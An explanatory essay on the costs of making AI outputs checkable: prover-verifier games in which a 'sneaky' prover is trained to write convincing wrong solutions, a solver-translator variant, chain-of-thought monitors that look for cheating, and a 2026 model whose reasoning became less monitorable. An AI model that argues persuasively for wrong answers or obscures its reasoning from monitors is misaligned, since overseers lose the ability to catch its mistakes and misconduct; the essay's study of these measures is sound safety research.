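People can sometimes trust an answer without knowing how the model found it, if the model also gives a solution they can check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, call a solution legible if people can recognise that it is correct and aren't fooled by similar-looking wrong ones. Making solutions legible is a different aim from explaining the model, because a solution can be easy to check without describing the calculations that produced the answer.

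Training a language model only to get answers right can make its solutions harder to check. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) describes a model trained this way on school mathematics problems. The model began to solve each problem in several ways, and its text later became largely unintelligible, although the answers were still right. Contractors who had 45 seconds to judge each solution made nearly twice as many errors on these solutions as on less heavily optimised ones.

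The researchers' remedy is a game between a large model, the prover, and a much smaller one, the verifier. It needs problems with known answers, and each round works as follows:

1. Train the verifier to give correct solutions higher scores than incorrect ones.
2. Train the prover in two roles. In the "helpful" role, it earns reward for correct solutions that the verifier scores highly. In the "sneaky" role, it earns reward for incorrect solutions that the verifier scores highly.
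3. Add the prover's new solutions to the verifier's training data, so that tricks that worked in this round are less likely to work in the next.

The small verifier stands in for a person with limited time. In the main experiment, it was trained with about a thousandth of the computing used to train the prover. A verifier a tenth of that size made training unstable and left the prover weak. With a verifier as large as the prover, the prover became accurate but its output was hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues can't rule out that better settings would have fixed both problems.

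The reward design also mattered. In the version that worked best, a solution that the verifier scored below average received a fixed penalty, whether or not it was correct. An above-average solution earned its score if it suited the prover's role and lost that amount if it didn't. A reward that put correctness first worked less well, possibly because the two roles developed such different styles that the verifier could tell them apart without checking the mathematics.

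Over several rounds, the helpful solutions became more accurate, and the contractors judged them more quickly and reliably. By the end, people could check them as well as they could check the original model's solutions. The sneaky solutions became harder for the contractors to catch, but that result comes from a pilot study with design flaws.

### The legibility tax

The legible model was still less accurate than the one trained only for correctness, at 60% compared with 80%, according to *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026). This 20-point difference is the legibility tax. OpenAI says the game achieved half of the improvement that came from training for correctness alone, which would mean the model started at about 40%.

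Whether to accept a less accurate model because it is more legible depends on whether anybody checks the answers. Suppose two models each attempt 100 problems, and the accurate model gets 80 right while the legible model gets 60 right. Checkers accept every correct solution, and they catch 30% of the accurate model's mistakes and 90% of the legible model's. They therefore accept 14 wrong answers from the accurate model and 4 from the legible one. The legible model is the better choice if accepting a wrong answer does more than twice as much harm as accepting a right answer does good. If nobody checks, the legible model is worse because it makes twice as many mistakes.

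Kirchner and colleagues warn that they may have overstated the legibility tax because the prover had to use the same text to work out the answer and to convince the verifier. They suggest that models could instead make rough notes first and write a clean solution afterwards, as people usually do with hard problems. They also tested only one fairly easy set of problems, so the tax could be larger or smaller on others.

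### Separating the solver from the translator

Kim and Lee followed this suggestion by dividing the work between two models. They first train a solver only to get the right answer, then freeze it. A translator rewrites each solution in a form that a small verifier can check, and earns reward only if it keeps the solver's answer. The translator again has a sneaky role, in which it has the right answer and must argue convincingly for a different one.

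They used small open models and tested them on 1,024 school mathematics problems:

| System | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Model before training | 9.6 |
| Solver alone | 57.0 |
| Solver and translator | 56.9 |
| One model trained to solve and convince | 22.3 |

The translator kept the solver's answer in 99.8% of cases, so adding it barely reduced accuracy. But the system has to write each solution twice, which takes more computation.

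The 22.3% is not a fair estimate of what the original method can achieve. Kim and Lee changed the models, the training algorithm and parts of the reward, and they stopped training after four rounds, compared with eight for the translator. The single model also could not reason privately before writing its proof, which Kim and Lee acknowledge could be another main cause of the legibility tax. Their experiment can't separate the two explanations, because the solver's text serves as the translator's private reasoning. A better test would let the single model write notes that the verifier never sees. If its accuracy then rose to nearly 57%, most of the tax would have come from the lack of private reasoning, and there would be little need for a second model.

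Kim and Lee also ran no test with people, so it is unclear how much legibility the translator adds. One of their sample outputs gives some reason for doubt. In the problem, a library lends 42 books one day and three times as many the next, and the task is to find the total. After eight rounds, the helpful translation calculates 42 and 126 and then states the answer, 168, without showing the addition. The sneaky translation has almost the same steps but gives 126 as the answer. Someone who read only the steps might find the wrong answer better supported. This is a single example, but it shows why anyone who claims to have removed the legibility tax should test legibility as well as accuracy.

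### Smaller models that reason for longer

Many recent language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Another model, called a monitor, can read this text for signs of problems such as cheating on a task. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) defines monitorability as how well a monitor can predict properties of the model's behaviour. In almost every setting the company studied, monitors did substantially better when they could read the reasoning than when they saw only the model's actions and answers.

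OpenAI trained a series of models to find out what developers give up for monitorability. The largest had about 100 times as much initial training as the smallest. OpenAI ran each model with different amounts of reasoning and compared models that scored equally well on mathematics, science and coding. A small model that reasoned for longer could match a larger one that reasoned briefly, and its reasoning was easier to monitor. One likely reason is that a larger model can do more of its reasoning internally for each token it writes.

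The company uses the term "monitorability tax" for both extra computing and a small loss of capability. Suppose a large model scores 70 with one unit of computing per task, and a small model needs three units to reach the same score. Choosing the small model triples the computing needed for each task. But if the developer was willing to use three units anyway, the large model could have reasoned for longer and might have scored 73, in which case the tax is three points.

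OpenAI describes the loss of capability as small and the gain in monitorability as large. However, it trained each model only once, and one of the medium-sized models did not fit the trend well. The comparison also leaves out waiting time, which could matter to someone using the model in conversation. The loss of capability might be different on tasks less like the training tasks.

Asking a model follow-up questions about what it has just done may provide some of the same benefit with less computing. In results it calls preliminary, OpenAI found that this generally improved monitorability, especially when the model had reasoned only briefly. A developer can limit the extra computing by asking these questions only in suspicious cases.

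The choice of training data may also make a model easier to monitor. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, trained two small models by reinforcement learning on mathematics, code, science and instruction-following. They multiplied the share of cases a monitor correctly flagged by the share it correctly cleared, so a monitor that was right 80% of the time on both would score 0.64. The models peaked at 0.54 and 0.42 when trained without instruction-following data, and reached 0.64 and 0.57 when a final stage of instruction-following was added, though they then trained for longer in total.

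In the same study, higher task scores did not reliably go with higher monitorability, and in some areas the two moved in opposite directions. A developer therefore can't assume that a more capable model will be easier to monitor. But the weak relationship means that some improvements in monitorability may be possible without reducing capability.

### GPT-6 Astra and the choice developers have made

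OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that deploying future models safely might require a monitorability tax. In September 2026 it began releasing GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model, to selected customers. The model card, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, reports a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with earlier models. At most output lengths, Astra was significantly less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol.

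In its safety overview, OpenAI reports that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break safety and security rules in alignment tests. It also says that keeping models' reasoning monitorable is still a central aim of its research. Customers therefore got a more capable model that behaved better in the company's tests, but its reasoning is less useful for checking its behaviour.

OpenAI has not published a comparison showing how much performance it would have had to give up to keep Astra's monitorability, so none of this shows that such a trade was possible. Fortune (2026) reports that the model uses looped transformers, a more efficient design that passes information through the same layers repeatedly. Several alarmed safety experts told the magazine they feared that other companies would copy and extend the design until nobody could follow their models' reasoning. They did not necessarily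 think it had made Astra itself harder to monitor.

These sources give no example of a developer releasing a weaker language model because its internals, answers or reasoning were easier to read. The sparse transformers and the prover-verifier models were research experiments, and OpenAI described the monitorability tax as something it might have to accept in future. A developer that accepted it alone would have higher costs or a weaker product than its competitors. According to Fortune, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, urged the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability. He warned that other companies might go further with less legible designs even if OpenAI did not.
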